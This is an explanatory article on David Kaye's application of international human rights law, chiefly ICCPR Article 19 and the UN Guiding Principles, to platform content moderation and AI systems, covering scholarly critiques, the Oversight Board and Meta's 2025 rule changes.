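# David Kaye on AI, content moderation and human rights law

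## Who is David Kaye, and what law does he work from?

David Kaye is a professor of international law at the University of California, Irvine. From 2014 to 2020 he was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an unpaid independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council. He argues that online platforms, AI systems and the laws that govern them should comply with international human rights law, and that neither a company's own discretion nor a voluntary ethics code is an adequate substitute. Much of his writing on technology applies a few lines of a 1966 treaty to online platforms and AI companies.

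### Career

Kaye earned his degrees at Berkeley and joined the US State Department as a lawyer in 1995, working in Washington and The Hague, according to UCI Law's faculty page, *David Kaye*. According to a biography from the International Criminal Court (ICC), he left in 2005, and his fields there included the laws of war, the use of force, nuclear non-proliferation and international claims. He came to online speech from treaty law, and his UN report on platforms reflects that background by setting out the legal framework before discussing what the companies do.

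He then became founding executive director of the international human rights programme at UCLA's law school, and later moved to Irvine, where he directs the International Justice Clinic. Students in the clinic work with activists and rights groups on research, fact-finding and policy documents. During his UN years they also did a good deal of the mandate's work. When his term ended, UCI Law (2020) described students researching cases and travelling with him on official missions. In 2019, while in the UN post, he published *Speech Police*, a short book on how companies, governments and activists fight over the rules for online expression.

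From 2020 to 2024 Kaye chaired the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, human rights and press freedom groups, investors and academic institutions. GNI promotes free expression and privacy when governments demand user data or the removal of content (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Seeks New Independent Chair for Board of Directors*, 2024). Companies hold seats on the board, and the members who welcomed Kaye's appointment included lawyers from Google and Microsoft (Global Network Initiative, 2020). He had previously written UN reports about such companies. He has since stayed on as an academic member (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Welcomes David Kaye as New Member*, 2024).

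According to UCI Law, he is also the US independent expert on the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's members on constitutional law, and a member of the international board of ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation named after the provision he works on most. He was a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania in 2025–2026.

### What a Special Rapporteur can do

The UN system of independent human rights experts dates from 1967, and the free expression post from 1993. Each expert covers one country or one subject. The US Government Accountability Office counted 46 subject mandates and 14 country mandates in *Independent Human Rights Experts*, its 2025 review for the Senate. The experts receive no UN salary and may hold a mandate for at most six years. Kaye served the full six years.

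The job's three main tools are reports, letters to governments and country visits. Kaye delivered twelve reports to the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly. An expert who hears of an alleged violation, or of a bad draft law, can write to the government concerned to ask for an explanation, and can send an urgent appeal when a serious violation looks imminent. UCI Law reported that Kaye sent nearly 1,500 such communications, or almost five a week for six years. The UN budget normally covers two country visits a year. The main limit is that, according to a 2001 United Nations fact sheet, experts can visit only with the approval of the authorities. Kaye's missions included Turkey, Tajikistan, Japan, Mexico, Liberia, Ecuador and Ethiopia.

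None of this is legally binding. A Special Rapporteur cannot strike down a law, fine a company, order a platform to restore a post, or even make people answer his questions. When Kaye called for comments for his 2018 report on platforms, 21 states and 29 other bodies replied. Only one of the 29 was a company, though several other companies agreed to meet him.

Any influence the post has comes from persuasion and from how courts, campaigners and officials use its reports. In ARTICLE 19's *UN civil society welcomes Irene Khan as new Special Rapporteur*, a 2020 statement greeting Kaye's successor, civil society groups credited the mandate's annual reports with setting "increasingly progressive international standards". The signatories are the mandate's natural allies, so the statement is better evidence that campaigners value the reports than that the reports affect governments.

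Seven of the twelve reports deal with technology. Kaye covered encryption and anonymity in 2015, the private sector's role in the digital age in 2016, and the companies that provide internet access in 2017. He covered platform content moderation and artificial intelligence in 2018, and the private surveillance industry and online hate speech in 2019.

### Article 19: opinion and expression

All of these reports are based on a treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 170 states had ratified by the time of Kaye's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018). Its Article 19 has three paragraphs, each with a different function. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors how states apply the Covenant, gives the most detailed official reading of them in its *General comment No. 34* (2011). The Committee's general comments are not themselves binding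 law, but Kaye relies on this one throughout.

Article 19(1) gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference, and the Committee allows no exception to it, even in a state of emergency. A government may not make it a crime to hold an opinion, harass or detain people for opinions it thinks they hold, or coerce anyone into holding a view or giving one up. People may also change their minds whenever and for whatever reason they like.

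Article 19(2) protects freedom of expression. It covers seeking out and receiving information and ideas as well as sharing them, across borders and through any medium. Seeking and receiving are rights of the audience, so a government that blocks a foreign news site interferes with the rights of its own citizens who want to read it, as well as those of the publisher. The Committee includes political argument, journalism, art, teaching, religious discussion and, expressly, internet-based expression. It also includes speech that many people would find deeply offensive, though a state may restrict some of that speech if it meets the conditions in the next paragraph.

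### The three-part test

Those conditions are in Article 19(3). A state that wants to restrict expression must show all three of legality, legitimacy, and necessity and proportionality. Suppose protesters with loudspeakers gather every evening outside a town hospital, and the town council wants to act.

Legality means that a restriction must be based on a law that is public and precise enough for people to know what they may do. A bylaw against "disruptive speech" fails because neither protesters nor police can tell what it covers, so in practice the officer on duty decides. A bylaw against loudspeakers within 100 metres of a hospital after 9 p.m. is precise enough to pass. Kaye holds that restrictions a government adopts in secret fail automatically, and that independent judges should generally oversee the rest.

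A restriction is legitimate only if its purpose is on the list in Article 19(3): the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Letting patients sleep falls under public health. Protecting the council from embarrassment over its hospital budget is not a listed purpose, and the Committee holds that states should not prohibit criticism of public institutions. The listed purposes also have limits. In one case, the Committee found that South Korea could not invoke national security to restrict a statement supporting a labour dispute. A state that appeals to public morals also may not base its idea of morality on a single tradition.

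Necessity and proportionality require that a restriction work, that it be the least intrusive measure that would work, and that its harm to expression not outweigh the interest it protects. For example, if turning off the loudspeakers at a protest would let patients sleep, the council may not ban the protest.

Two of the Committee's own cases show how it applies the necessity test. A ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect the language of another community, fails if the state could protect that language without restricting expression. But the Committee accepted a Canadian decision to move a teacher who had published material hostile to a religious group into a non-teaching job, because the aim was to protect children of that faith in the school district. Reasonable people could disagree about the second result. Questions of legality and legitimacy often have fairly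 clear answers, but necessity requires judging how bad the harm is and what else might have prevented it.

The state bears the burden of proof. It must identify the precise threat and show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat; a general appeal to security or order is not enough. The Committee also refuses to give governments a "margin of appreciation", the leeway a court leaves to national authorities to judge their own circumstances. The Committee takes this approach because freedom is the rule and restriction the exception, and it warns states not to reverse them. Online, too, a restriction on a website should normally target specific content, and a blanket ban on a site or system is incompatible with Article 19(3).

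### Article 20: incitement

Article 19(3) permits states to restrict expression, while Article 20(2) requires them to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. A man who tells his neighbours that he despises their religion has said something hateful, but the state must prohibit it only if he advocates hatred in a way that amounts to such incitement.

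The Committee and Kaye both hold that a law under Article 20(2) must still pass the three-part test. States must have some incitement law, but one with vague wording or excessive penalties violates the Covenant. The Committee also rejects other laws that governments often group with incitement laws. It considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the Covenant outside the narrow circumstances of Article 20(2), and it says the same, without that exception, of laws that punish people for mistaken opinions about historical events.

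### How the law reaches companies

The Covenant is difficult to apply to Facebook or YouTube because states, not companies, ratify treaties and take on the obligations in them. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014), the UN's human rights office confirms the general understanding that human rights treaty obligations fall on states only. A platform that deletes a lawful post has therefore not breached Article 19. If a government ordered the deletion, the government has to justify it under the three-part test.

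The Covenant applies indirectly to private conduct. The Human Rights Committee reads it as requiring states to protect people from private actors who would impair their freedom of opinion and expression, at least where the right can apply between private parties. A state is not automatically responsible for what a company does, but it can breach its own obligations by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent or redress the company's abuse. Each national legislature still decides what responsibilities companies have, and some legislatures want platforms to censor more.

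Kaye applies human rights law to companies through the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a Harvard professor whom the UN Secretary-General had appointed to clarify businesses' human rights responsibilities, wrote the 31 principles after six years of research and 47 consultations and expert meetings. The Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They distinguish the state's duty to protect human rights from a company's responsibility to respect them. Under Principle 12, a company should respect, at a minimum, the rights in the main international human rights instruments, including the Covenant, which protects free expression. This responsibility applies to businesses of every size, wherever they operate, and whether or not the local government meets its own obligations.

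In practice the responsibility to respect has three components. Take a social network that plans to open in a country with serious ethnic tension.

- It needs a policy commitment to human rights, which its most senior management has approved, which the public can read, and which carries through into operating rules. A statement on the website does not count for much if the moderation team works to different instructions.
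- It needs human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding out whom the business may harm and acting on the answer. Before launch the company would study how its service could affect people's rights in that country (a human rights impact assessment) and consult the groups most at risk. It would then change its plans where necessary, track whether the changes worked and report on the results. It would repeat the study before a major policy change, or if tensions rose.
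- It needs a remedy for people whom it has harmed. For a user whose account it wrongly closed, this could mean a complaints process that is able to reverse the decision.

Kaye stresses that when local law conflicts with human rights, a company should look for ways to respect international standards as far as it can, which gives the company a reason to resist or narrow a censorship demand. He thinks this is an advantage for companies, since they can answer a government by citing law that the government has ratified.

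The Guiding Principles are not binding. Their text rules out any reading that creates new obligations in international law, and national law largely determines a company's legal liability. Kaye also calls them "non-binding", but argues that companies should adopt them given companies' "overwhelming role in public life globally". In 2018, seven years after the Council endorsed the Guiding Principles, he found that few companies applied human rights principles in their operations, and that most of those that did thought the principles mattered only when a government made threats or demands.

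The UN's human rights office still objects to the word "voluntary". It points out in the United Nations guidance that states' duty to protect is in most cases a treaty obligation, that many countries have written parts of the corporate responsibility into domestic law, that contracts can include it, and that companies that ignore it may lose customers, staff and investors. The point about states is sound, but a company's legal obligations depend on where it operates and what it has signed, and reputational pressure works only on companies that care about their reputation. If a platform removes a lawful post without giving a reason and offers no appeal, it falls short of the Guiding Principles, but the user has no claim against it under the Covenant.

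## How would human rights law change what platforms remove?

Human rights law would change how platforms decide more than what they ban. A company that adopted the proposal in Kaye's 2018 report would still remove direct threats, incitement to violence and images of child sexual abuse. It would also have to write rules that users can understand, choose the mildest measure that works, give reasons, hear appeals and repair its mistakes. Some posts that platforms now delete would stay up, though the law often leaves open which ones.

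### "Platform law"

Kaye based the report on companies' terms of service, the written submissions, and visits to the headquarters of Facebook, GitHub, Google, Reddit and Twitter. He also spoke with Microsoft, Yahoo and the messaging company Line, and consulted civil society groups in Bangkok and Geneva. He still hoped to visit companies in Beijing, Moscow, Seoul and Tokyo, so his account of how moderation works inside companies mostly covers American firms.

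Kaye called the companies' rules "platform law", a private system with little clarity, consistency or accountability. Twitter's terms let it close an account "for any or no reason", and the Chinese search company Baidu claimed a similar power over posts. The content rules were vague. Twitter prohibited behaviour that "incites fear about a protected group", while Facebook tried to separate "direct attacks" from content that was merely distasteful. Moderators often had only minutes to apply such rules. When a post was removed, users might receive a stock message or hear nothing. Outside copyright disputes, very few companies let them contest the removal.

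Platforms mistakenly removed both too little and too much. Women, refugees and persecuted minorities reported abuse that platforms failed to stop, while platforms reportedly took down gay and transgender activism, evidence of war crimes and reporting on ethnic cleansing.

Vague rules also help governments. When a government asks for a post to be removed under national law, the company normally blocks it only in that country, whereas a removal under the company's own terms usually applies worldwide. Officials therefore have a reason to report posts as breaches of company rules, and Kaye found that they increasingly did so.

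### What the three-part test asks of a company

Kaye's remedy is "human rights by default". Companies would write the three-part test into their own rules and follow it when they restrict speech. He considered national laws an unsuitable basis because a global service needs common rules, and he thought each company's idea of its "community" shifted with its business model.

For a company, legality means that users can predict which posts will break the rules. WeChat's ban on "otherwise objectionable" content clearly fails this test. By 2019 YouTube, Facebook and Twitter all had detailed policies against content that promotes hatred, but these also failed because they did not explain what counts as promotion. Kaye wants companies to publish real cases, or detailed hypothetical ones, alongside the rules. He also wants them to explain exceptions such as "newsworthiness", which let a company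 keep up a post that would otherwise break its rules.

On legitimacy, Kaye thinks companies can rely mainly on the rights of others, such as the right to privacy, to vote, or to speak without being harassed offline. He does not think a company can assess threats to national security or public order, so he thinks it should restrict hate speech on those grounds only when a state lawfully orders it to.

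Necessity matters more for a platform than for a government, because a platform has more tools. It can label a post, limit sharing, stop recommending it, cut off its advertising income or hide it in one country. Kaye borrows three steps from Evelyn Aswad (2018), in *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online*, a law professor who favours applying the Covenant to platforms:

1. Look for ways to protect the interest at stake without interfering with speech.
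2. If none is enough, choose the tool that interferes least.
3. Check that it works, and show the evidence.

The third step is the hardest because a company that deletes posts would have to find out whether deletion reduces harm or just moves the speech to a smaller site. Susan Benesch (2020) suggests in *But Facebook's Not a Country* that it could also be the most useful step. Companies hold enormous amounts of data on rule-breaking and would have to share what they learned from it.

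Kaye also asks companies to stop treating every protected characteristic as equally vulnerable. According to Benesch, this mechanical approach led Facebook to make an exception in its internal rules for hate speech against "subsets" such as Black drivers or female drivers. Its public rules prohibited hate speech against Black people and against women, and did not disclose the exception.

A company could still ban speech that the Covenant protects from governments. Kaye's example is an ethnic slur. The word on its own would not be subject to restriction under human rights law, but a company may prohibit it if it explains in advance why its rule differs. This is a large concession, and much of the later criticism depends on it.

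### Incitement and speech that is only hateful

No human rights treaty defines "hate speech", so Kaye (2019), in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, starts from incitement. Article 20(2) applies to the person who advocates hatred, not to someone who shares a hateful post to report or condemn it, or who offers an offensive reading of a religious text. Kaye would extend its protection beyond nationality, race and religion to sex, disability, sexual orientation and the other grounds human rights law now recognises.

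To identify incitement he uses the Rabat Plan of Action, guidance from a group of experts whom the UN human rights office convened. Under the plan, incitement means statements about a group that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against its members. Six factors help a court decide whether a case is serious enough for criminal law:

- the social and political context at the time
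- the speaker's standing with the audience
- the speaker's intent (negligence and recklessness are not enough)
- the content and form of the speech, including how direct and provocative it was
- its reach, including whether the audience had the means to act
- the likelihood of harm, and how soon it might follow

Kaye wants companies to weigh the same factors, though not in the way a criminal court would. He would give politicians no general exemption. He considers incitement by a leader almost certainly more harmful than incitement by an ordinary user, but accepts that context may sometimes justify leaving up a politician's post as political speech.

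Most hateful posts fall short of incitement. Kaye thinks states should answer declarations of prejudice with education and public condemnation, and may restrict them only if the restriction meets the conditions in Article 19(3). A state may have a better case for restricting a message that targets one identifiable person, because it can point to that person's rights.

Platforms' rules go well beyond Article 20(2). The Future of Free Speech (2023) found that the average number of protected characteristics in platforms' policies had more than doubled since 2010, and that the policies had expanded to cover harmful stereotypes, conspiracy theories and curses. The group considered this growth inconsistent with the human rights standards that most of the companies had promised to respect. It compared the policies with Article 20(2), but that provision is only a minimum, so going beyond it is weak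 evidence of inconsistency. Kaye also asks companies to protect the broadest possible range of groups. A vague ban on stereotypes is harder to defend because it conflicts with the legality test, however many groups it covers.

### A post before an election

Suppose that four days before an election, a candidate with 400,000 followers writes, "Lowlanders are vermin. On Sunday we clear them out." Lowlanders are an ethnic minority in this invented country, and gangs have attacked their shops in the past week.

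A moderator would first ask whether the post is incitement. The attacks make the context dangerous, the candidate has influence over the readers, and many of them could act on the post at polling stations. The wording is direct and dehumanising. Intent is less clear, because "clear them out" might mean voting out the Lowlanders' party, but that reading is hard to believe if the candidate has also praised the attacks. Violence is already under way, so more harm is likely and imminent. The platform should remove the post.

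If a student with 40 followers posts the same words in a town with no recent violence, the post is probably not incitement, so the moderator turns to Article 19(3). The moderator checks whether the platform published a clear rule against comparing ethnic groups to animals, and whether a restriction would protect Lowlanders' rights, such as the right to vote without intimidation. If both answers are yes, the moderator must still decide whether the restriction is necessary, and deletion is hard to justify while something milder would work. The platform could leave the post on the student's page, stop recommending it and block resharing until after the vote. If copies spread anyway, the case for removal gets stronger. In either version, a journalist who quotes the candidate's words to report them should be able to keep that post up.

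Two companies can apply the test honestly and reach different results. Another moderator could delete the student's post and defend the decision. Kaye would let a company ban calling any ethnic group "vermin" if it gave its reasons.

### Notice, appeal and remedy

Whatever the platform does, Kaye wants the student to find out about it, be able to appeal, and get a reasoned answer that the public can also read. A platform without a proper appeal favours people who report posts over people who write them. Users have exploited this by mass-reporting posts that supported Muslims or sexual minorities.

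Restoring a post or account does not always repair the damage. If a platform suspends an organiser's account during a protest and restores it a week later, the protest may be over. Kaye suggests remedies that range from reinstatement and a public acknowledgement to settlements for harm to reputation. His 2019 report adds remedies for the targets of hate speech, such as requiring a suspended user to apologise before returning. He warned that legislatures and courts might have to step in if companies kept failing to provide remedies.

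He also wants each company to build up a kind of "case law", a public collection of decisions detailed enough to show how it interprets its own rules. Aggregate figures cannot do this, because the student could not learn from the total number of hate speech removals whether "vermin" is acceptable.

### Social media councils and the Oversight Board

Appeals on every decision would be expensive, and Kaye's preferred solution is a social media council, an idea he took from ARTICLE 19. Like a press council, it would hear complaints about many companies. It would take cases that met set criteria, collect public comment on recurring problems and publish its reasoning. Sharing one council would also keep costs down for small platforms and new entrants.

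In January 2019 Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, published a draft charter for an Oversight Board that would review its content decisions independently (BSR, *Human Rights Review*, 2019). The board is narrower than a council because it covers only Meta's services. A trust that the company set up funds the board, whereas a council would not depend on a single company in this way.

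Kaye wrote to Facebook about the draft on 1 May 2019. In the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression calls for oversight board's review* (2019), he called the absence of human rights law from the board's review standards "concerning". He objected that Facebook could still remove members it deemed to have violated their terms of appointment. He also asked for transparency about how the company chose members, and for enough fact-finding resources to judge whether a decision met human rights standards.

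*To Protect Freedom of Expression, Why Not Steal Victory* (Aswad, 2020) describes a split in the consultation feedback that Facebook summarised that June. Many civil society groups sided with Kaye, while others feared that human rights law was inconsistent and would protect speech too weakly. The final charter was a compromise, under which the board measures decisions against Facebook's own policies and values but pays particular attention to human rights norms on free expression.

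In practice the board has given the Covenant a bigger role than that wording suggests. In 2022 it ruled on a video posted by a Croatian page that portrayed ethnic Serbs as rats. About 40 moderators had found no violation, apparently because the video made the comparison without stating it outright. The board held that Meta should have removed the video. It considered the company's hate speech rule and then applied the tests of legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality, much as a court would when reviewing a state's restriction on speech under Article 19(3). Meta is bound by the board's rulings on individual posts but not by its policy recommendations.

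### Does the law settle hard cases?

The legal scholar evelyn douek gives the fullest critique in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021). She shares Kaye's aim and calls human rights law the "least-worst option". She judges the law by whether consulting it would change the policy a platform's lawyer adopts, and argues that in most hard cases it would not.

Aswad's main example is Holocaust denial. In 1996 the Human Rights Committee found no violation when France convicted an academic for it, but in its 2011 general comment the Committee rejected laws of that kind. Facebook refused for years to ban denial, and Aswad pointed out that it could have justified this under human rights law. In October 2020 Facebook banned denial after a public campaign, and Twitter followed within days. It is unclear whether the bans breached the companies' human rights responsibilities,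 because deleting a post is a milder restriction than imprisonment.

Scale makes the problem worse. Facebook removed 35.7 million pieces of adult nudity in one quarter of 2020. A state could not ban most of this content, but a platform that had to carry it would be a very different service. Human rights law developed around individual cases, while a company that makes billions of decisions has to choose in advance whether to err towards deleting innocent posts or leaving up harmful ones. douek finds little in the law to guide that choice.

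She worries most that, if the law rules out so little, companies can benefit from its reputation without having to change much. Facebook said that it grounded its rules in human rights law, but researchers who watched its staff write those rules did not see them refer to specific human rights norms.

Kaye says, in a passage douek quotes, that companies have "ample jurisprudence to draw from" in the regional human rights courts, national courts and UN bodies. That is a good answer for many disputes over political criticism or incitement, but a weaker one for Holocaust denial. The European Court of Human Rights has allowed states to punish Holocaust denial, while Kaye holds that regional rulings cannot justify a departure from UN standards. This gives him a rule for choosing between the authorities, but Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all ended up banning Holocaust denial, a policy the stricter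 UN standard disfavours.

Aswad is more optimistic. She tested Twitter's hate speech rules against Article 19 and concluded in 2018 that aligning company rules with it was feasible and desirable, though some points needed further discussion. In a 2020 article, she replied to scholars who doubted the value of human rights law for platforms, arguing that it is more coherent and protects more speech than they thought.

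Benesch takes a position between them. She wants companies to comply with the Covenant, not just "respect" it, but thinks someone must first adapt rules that diplomats wrote for states. A company has no national security to protect, so it should not restrict speech on that ground by its own judgement. The Rabat factors also need adapting. Intent is hard to judge online, and people who share a post may not want what its author wanted. Waiting until violence is imminent is a bigger problem, because by then it is usually too late to prevent it.

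Kaye had already accepted part of this by treating the Rabat factors as a guide for companies and leaving national security to states. He and Benesch differ on public order. Benesch would let a company act on its own to prevent mass violence, while Kaye would have it wait for a lawful order. In practice the difference is small, because Kaye would let the company act to protect the lives of people under threat.

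Indeterminacy also explains only some moderation failures. During anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka in March 2018, a user reported a Facebook post that called for the killing of all Muslims, including children. According to Benesch, Facebook replied six days later that the post broke no rule. This is not a hard case under any theory of rights, and douek says of incitement to genocide that Facebook should not need human rights law to know that it is wrong. But Kaye also asks for due diligence, including moderators who know the language and regular study of the risks in each country, which is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

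### Meta's rule changes in 2025

In 2021 Meta adopted a human rights policy that committed it to the Guiding Principles. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful conduct and stop using automated systems to search for less serious violations. The new rules let users call people mentally ill because they are gay or transgender.

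On substance, Meta has an argument under Article 19. Governments could rarely justify punishing such remarks, and Kaye had long objected to platforms removing lawful speech. But he also wanted companies to deal with abuse that drives minorities offline, and to consult the groups at risk before changing their rules.

The way Meta made the changes is much harder to defend. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and for publishing nothing about any prior human rights assessment, which the Guiding Principles call for. The Board recommended that Meta examine the changes' effects on human rights, but Meta was free to reject this policy recommendation.

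## What does he say AI does to free expression, and why are ethics codes not enough?

In August 2018 Kaye sent the UN General Assembly a report on AI, a companion to his April report on platforms. He argued that AI increasingly determines what people see online and which of their posts stay up, mostly without their knowledge. He said companies and governments should therefore tell people when a machine makes such decisions, explain how it works, let outsiders check it, and have a human review complaints. He thought ethics codes could help with the details but could not replace human rights law.

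### What he meant by AI

Kaye used "AI" to mean a "constellation" of technologies that let computers assist or replace people in tasks such as making decisions. He thought the term was misleading because it suggests that machines follow the same concepts and rules as human intelligence. In October 2018 he said it was time to "demystify" the subject, according to UN News' *In a ‘difficult year’ for freedom of expression, AI and digital security* (2018). Nearly all of his report deals with narrow AI, meaning systems that perform one kind of task, such as translating text or ranking search results.

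One of his examples is a border system that picks out travellers for extra checks. It relies on visa status and criminal history instead of an officer's impression of someone's face, so it could reduce prejudice. But if the police have arrested members of one ethnic group more readily than others, the criminal records contain that bias. In *Safeguarding human rights in the age of AI*, an Orange interview, he warned that such a tool could systematically profile an ethnic group. Officers who trust the machine may also stop questioning its choices, and a system that learns from data may produce results that its designers did not foresee.

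### Ranking, moderation and advertising

A search engine or social media feed ranks far more material than anyone could read, and few people look at what it puts last. Kaye saw benefits in this, including access to information in more languages, but he objected to ranking posts by how likely users are to react to them. Such ranking can favour inflammatory posts and disinformation, bury independent writers with small audiences, and reward people who use bots or borrow a popular hashtag. Users see only the result, which often even the company cannot fully explain.

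Platforms also use AI to find posts that break their rules. Some tools compare the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known terrorist or child abuse images. Others search for prohibited words or try to work out what a post means, which is much harder. Kaye's best example is DeepText, a tool Instagram used to try to detect "toxic" comments. DeepText learned from data in which people associated "Mexican" with "illegal", and it came to treat "Mexican" as a slur without anyone at Instagram having to write such a rule. A filter like this could hide a comment by someone who is proud to be Mexican. That would be discriminatory, and it would also fail the legality test because the person could not have predicted it from the published rules.

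He expected most of the errors to be wrongful deletions. A company has little to lose by deleting an innocent post, and governments were pressing for fast automated removal of terrorist and hateful material. Human moderators were only a partial safeguard, because people tend to defer to a machine they assume is objective. Some platforms claimed their systems were more accurate than human moderators, but the public did not know how much the companies relied on automation without human input.

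Advertisers use AI to choose their audiences. Companies infer people's religion, health or sexual orientation from their behaviour online, even when people have never disclosed this information. According to press investigations Kaye cited, Facebook had let advertisers hide job advertisements from older workers and housing advertisements from people of particular races. This concerns free expression because Article 19 protects the right to receive information, and a 55-year-old who never sees a vacancy does not know she has missed it. Political campaigns can also send each group of voters a different message, which makes it harder for opponents and journalists to answer them.

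### Can hidden ranking interfere with an opinion?

The most original part of the report concerns Article 19(1), which protects the right to hold opinions and allows no exceptions. Lawyers usually associate it with governments that punish or indoctrinate people. Kaye asked whether a search engine or news feed could also interfere with that right.

Kaye reasoned that a right to hold an opinion includes a right to form one. The Human Rights Committee has held that forming an opinion requires freedom from undue coercion. In a 2003 case against South Korea, which had pressed a prisoner to renounce his political beliefs, the Committee found that offers of better treatment could also interfere with the right. Newspapers and advertisers have always tried to influence opinion, and people don't consider a newspaper's front page a violation of the Covenant. But AI tailors what it shows to each person,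 and a few companies handle most searches, so users can hardly avoid this tailoring. They may also mistake the results for an objective account because they cannot see how the company chose them.

Kaye acknowledged that there was little case law on interference with opinion and that he had "more questions than answers", and he did not claim to have established a violation. He asked companies to disclose, at a minimum, how they rank material and how they check their systems for social, cultural and political bias.

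The caution was sensible, because no interference with an absolute right can be justified. Every search engine has to rank some results first, so if any unseen influence counted as interference, all search engines would interfere with opinion all the time. A court would need a threshold, and the South Korean case does not supply an obvious one, since the prisoner knew that officials were trying to change his mind.

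Secret manipulation seems the most likely practice to count as coercion. A dominant search engine that quietly demoted one candidate before an election, while claiming to be neutral, would come much closer to coercion than one that ranked pages by how many other pages linked to them. The right to seek and receive information is an easier legal basis for assessing ordinary ranking, because that right allows justified limits.

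The law has developed slightly since then. According to the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts*, voters' freedom to form an opinion includes access to all kinds of information that would let them decide properly. This guidance concerns elections and does not settle when a ranking becomes an interference.

The question has also become more pressing. According to Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva the world can anchor AI governance in free expression*, generative AI, which produces text and images, now reaches more than a billion people, and search engines often show an AI-written summary. In 2018 a suspicious user could scroll down to the tenth result, but someone who reads only the summary may never learn that the sources disagreed.

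### The case against relying on ethics codes

By 2018 companies and governments were publishing many AI ethics codes. The digital rights group Access Now later called these guidelines "toothless" in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*. Kaye thought that enthusiasm for ethics often implied resistance to regulation based on human rights. He was concerned that a British parliamentary committee had written a 200-page report on AI without mentioning human rights.

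His argument runs roughly as follows, though he leaves the third step implicit:

1. Human rights law binds every state, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights.
2. Human rights law entitles people to a remedy when someone violates their rights.
3. The organisations that an ethics code governs usually choose the code, so they decide what it requires and what happens if they break it.
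4. An ethics code may therefore help people apply human rights to a particular problem, but it cannot replace them.

On Freedex (2018), the website of his UN mandate, the summary is blunter: "Ethics-based frameworks are not enough."

This argument is sound for governments. If a ministry buys software to screen social media posts, the Covenant applies regardless of what its ethics board thinks. The argument is weaker for companies, which develop most AI, because neither the Covenant nor the Guiding Principles bind them. Like an ethics code, a human rights policy is voluntary for a company and easy to neglect, as Meta's handling of its 2025 rule changes suggests.

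Human rights do have an advantage over ethics codes, because companies do not write them. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) compare definitions of responsible AI and find that the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes respect for human rights and democracy, while Google's refers to human-centred, transparent, fair and ethical use. A company can largely decide for itself what "fair" means. Once it commits to Article 19, which it cannot rewrite, critics can compare its conduct with the Human Rights Committee's decisions. States' duty to protect human rights also gives legislatures a reason to make the standard binding.

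Human rights law also leaves many design choices open, including which kind of mistake to prefer, a question douek raised. Suppose a platform can set its filter to delete 1,000 innocent posts a day and miss 100 cases of incitement, or to delete 100 innocent posts and miss 1,000 cases. Free expression and protection from violence are both human rights, and the Covenant does not specify how much of one to give up for the other. Kaye largely allowed for this, calling ethics a "critical framework" for particular problems and wanting codes to develop the content of human rights in specific circumstances. In this example, the law would rule out a filter that made most of its mistakes against one ethnic group, and an ethics code could inform much of the remaining choice.

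Lane writes in *Clarifying human rights standards through artificial intelligence initiatives* that support for an approach based on human rights law has grown among academics and practitioners. This approach has not replaced ethics codes. Aaronson and Moreno still describe the rules between AI developers and users as a patchwork of international agreements, national regulations, voluntary ethics principles and each developer's own terms.

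### Disclosure, assessments, audits and appeals

If a platform planned to introduce an automated hate speech filter in a new country, Kaye would want it to add an outside review to its own human rights impact assessment and publish the results. He would also want the platform to correct gaps and prejudice in the training data and keep checking whether the filter treats some groups worse than others.

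Once the filter is running, Kaye wants users to be told about it through notices such as pop-up boxes, which he compares to the signs that announce security cameras. The company should also publish how many posts the filter removes, how often moderators approve its suggestions, how often users appeal and how often they win. These figures are more useful together. If moderators approve 99% of the suggestions, the filter may be very accurate, or the moderators may be approving them with little scrutiny. If users then win half of their appeals, the second explanation becomes more likely, although people with a good case are also more likely to appeal.

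Kaye said independent auditors should then examine the system regularly and publish what they find. Companies reply that audits would expose trade secrets. He accepted that this concern might be well founded, but suggested that a company could share its algorithm in confidence with outside experts, or show it to a regulator, as makers of gambling machines do in Australia and New Zealand. It might also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a program has some property without revealing the program. He was stricter about sales to governments, because a public body cannot account for decisions if its supplier refuses to explain the system.

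Companies had also begun to automate their handling of complaints. Kaye doubted that an automatic reply could be an effective remedy and wanted humans to review users' complaints and appeals. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance whose board he later chaired, supports some of his proposals. Its *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry* calls for due diligence, transparency and effective redress throughout an AI system's life.

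Kaye advised companies to concentrate on telling users what a system is for and how it affects them, rather than on its source code or training data. He also asked companies to make "all AI code fully auditable". These recommendations look inconsistent, but he probably meant the explanations for ordinary users and the code for expert auditors. Making "all" code auditable is still a lot to ask, since that includes a small firm's spam filter as well as Google's search engine.

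An auditor would also learn less from code than this recommendation implies. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends largely on numbers learned from data, and Kaye himself noted that even an expert may be unable to follow its logic. An auditor could often learn more by testing the working system, for instance by submitting the same insult about fifty ethnic groups and comparing the results.

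Kaye was also torn about legislation. He warned that a comprehensive AI law might be a poor fit for such an innovative field, and preferred rules for particular sectors and existing data protection law. Yet he wanted states to pursue rules requiring businesses to conduct impact assessments and audits. A state that imposed those duties in every sector would have something close to a general AI law.

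### What has aged since 2018

Kaye called artificial general intelligence, a computer system that matches or surpasses people across many domains, "still-distant". He expected progress to remain in narrow AI for the foreseeable future. That forecast has held up poorly, since a single language model can now translate, write software, answer questions and moderate posts.

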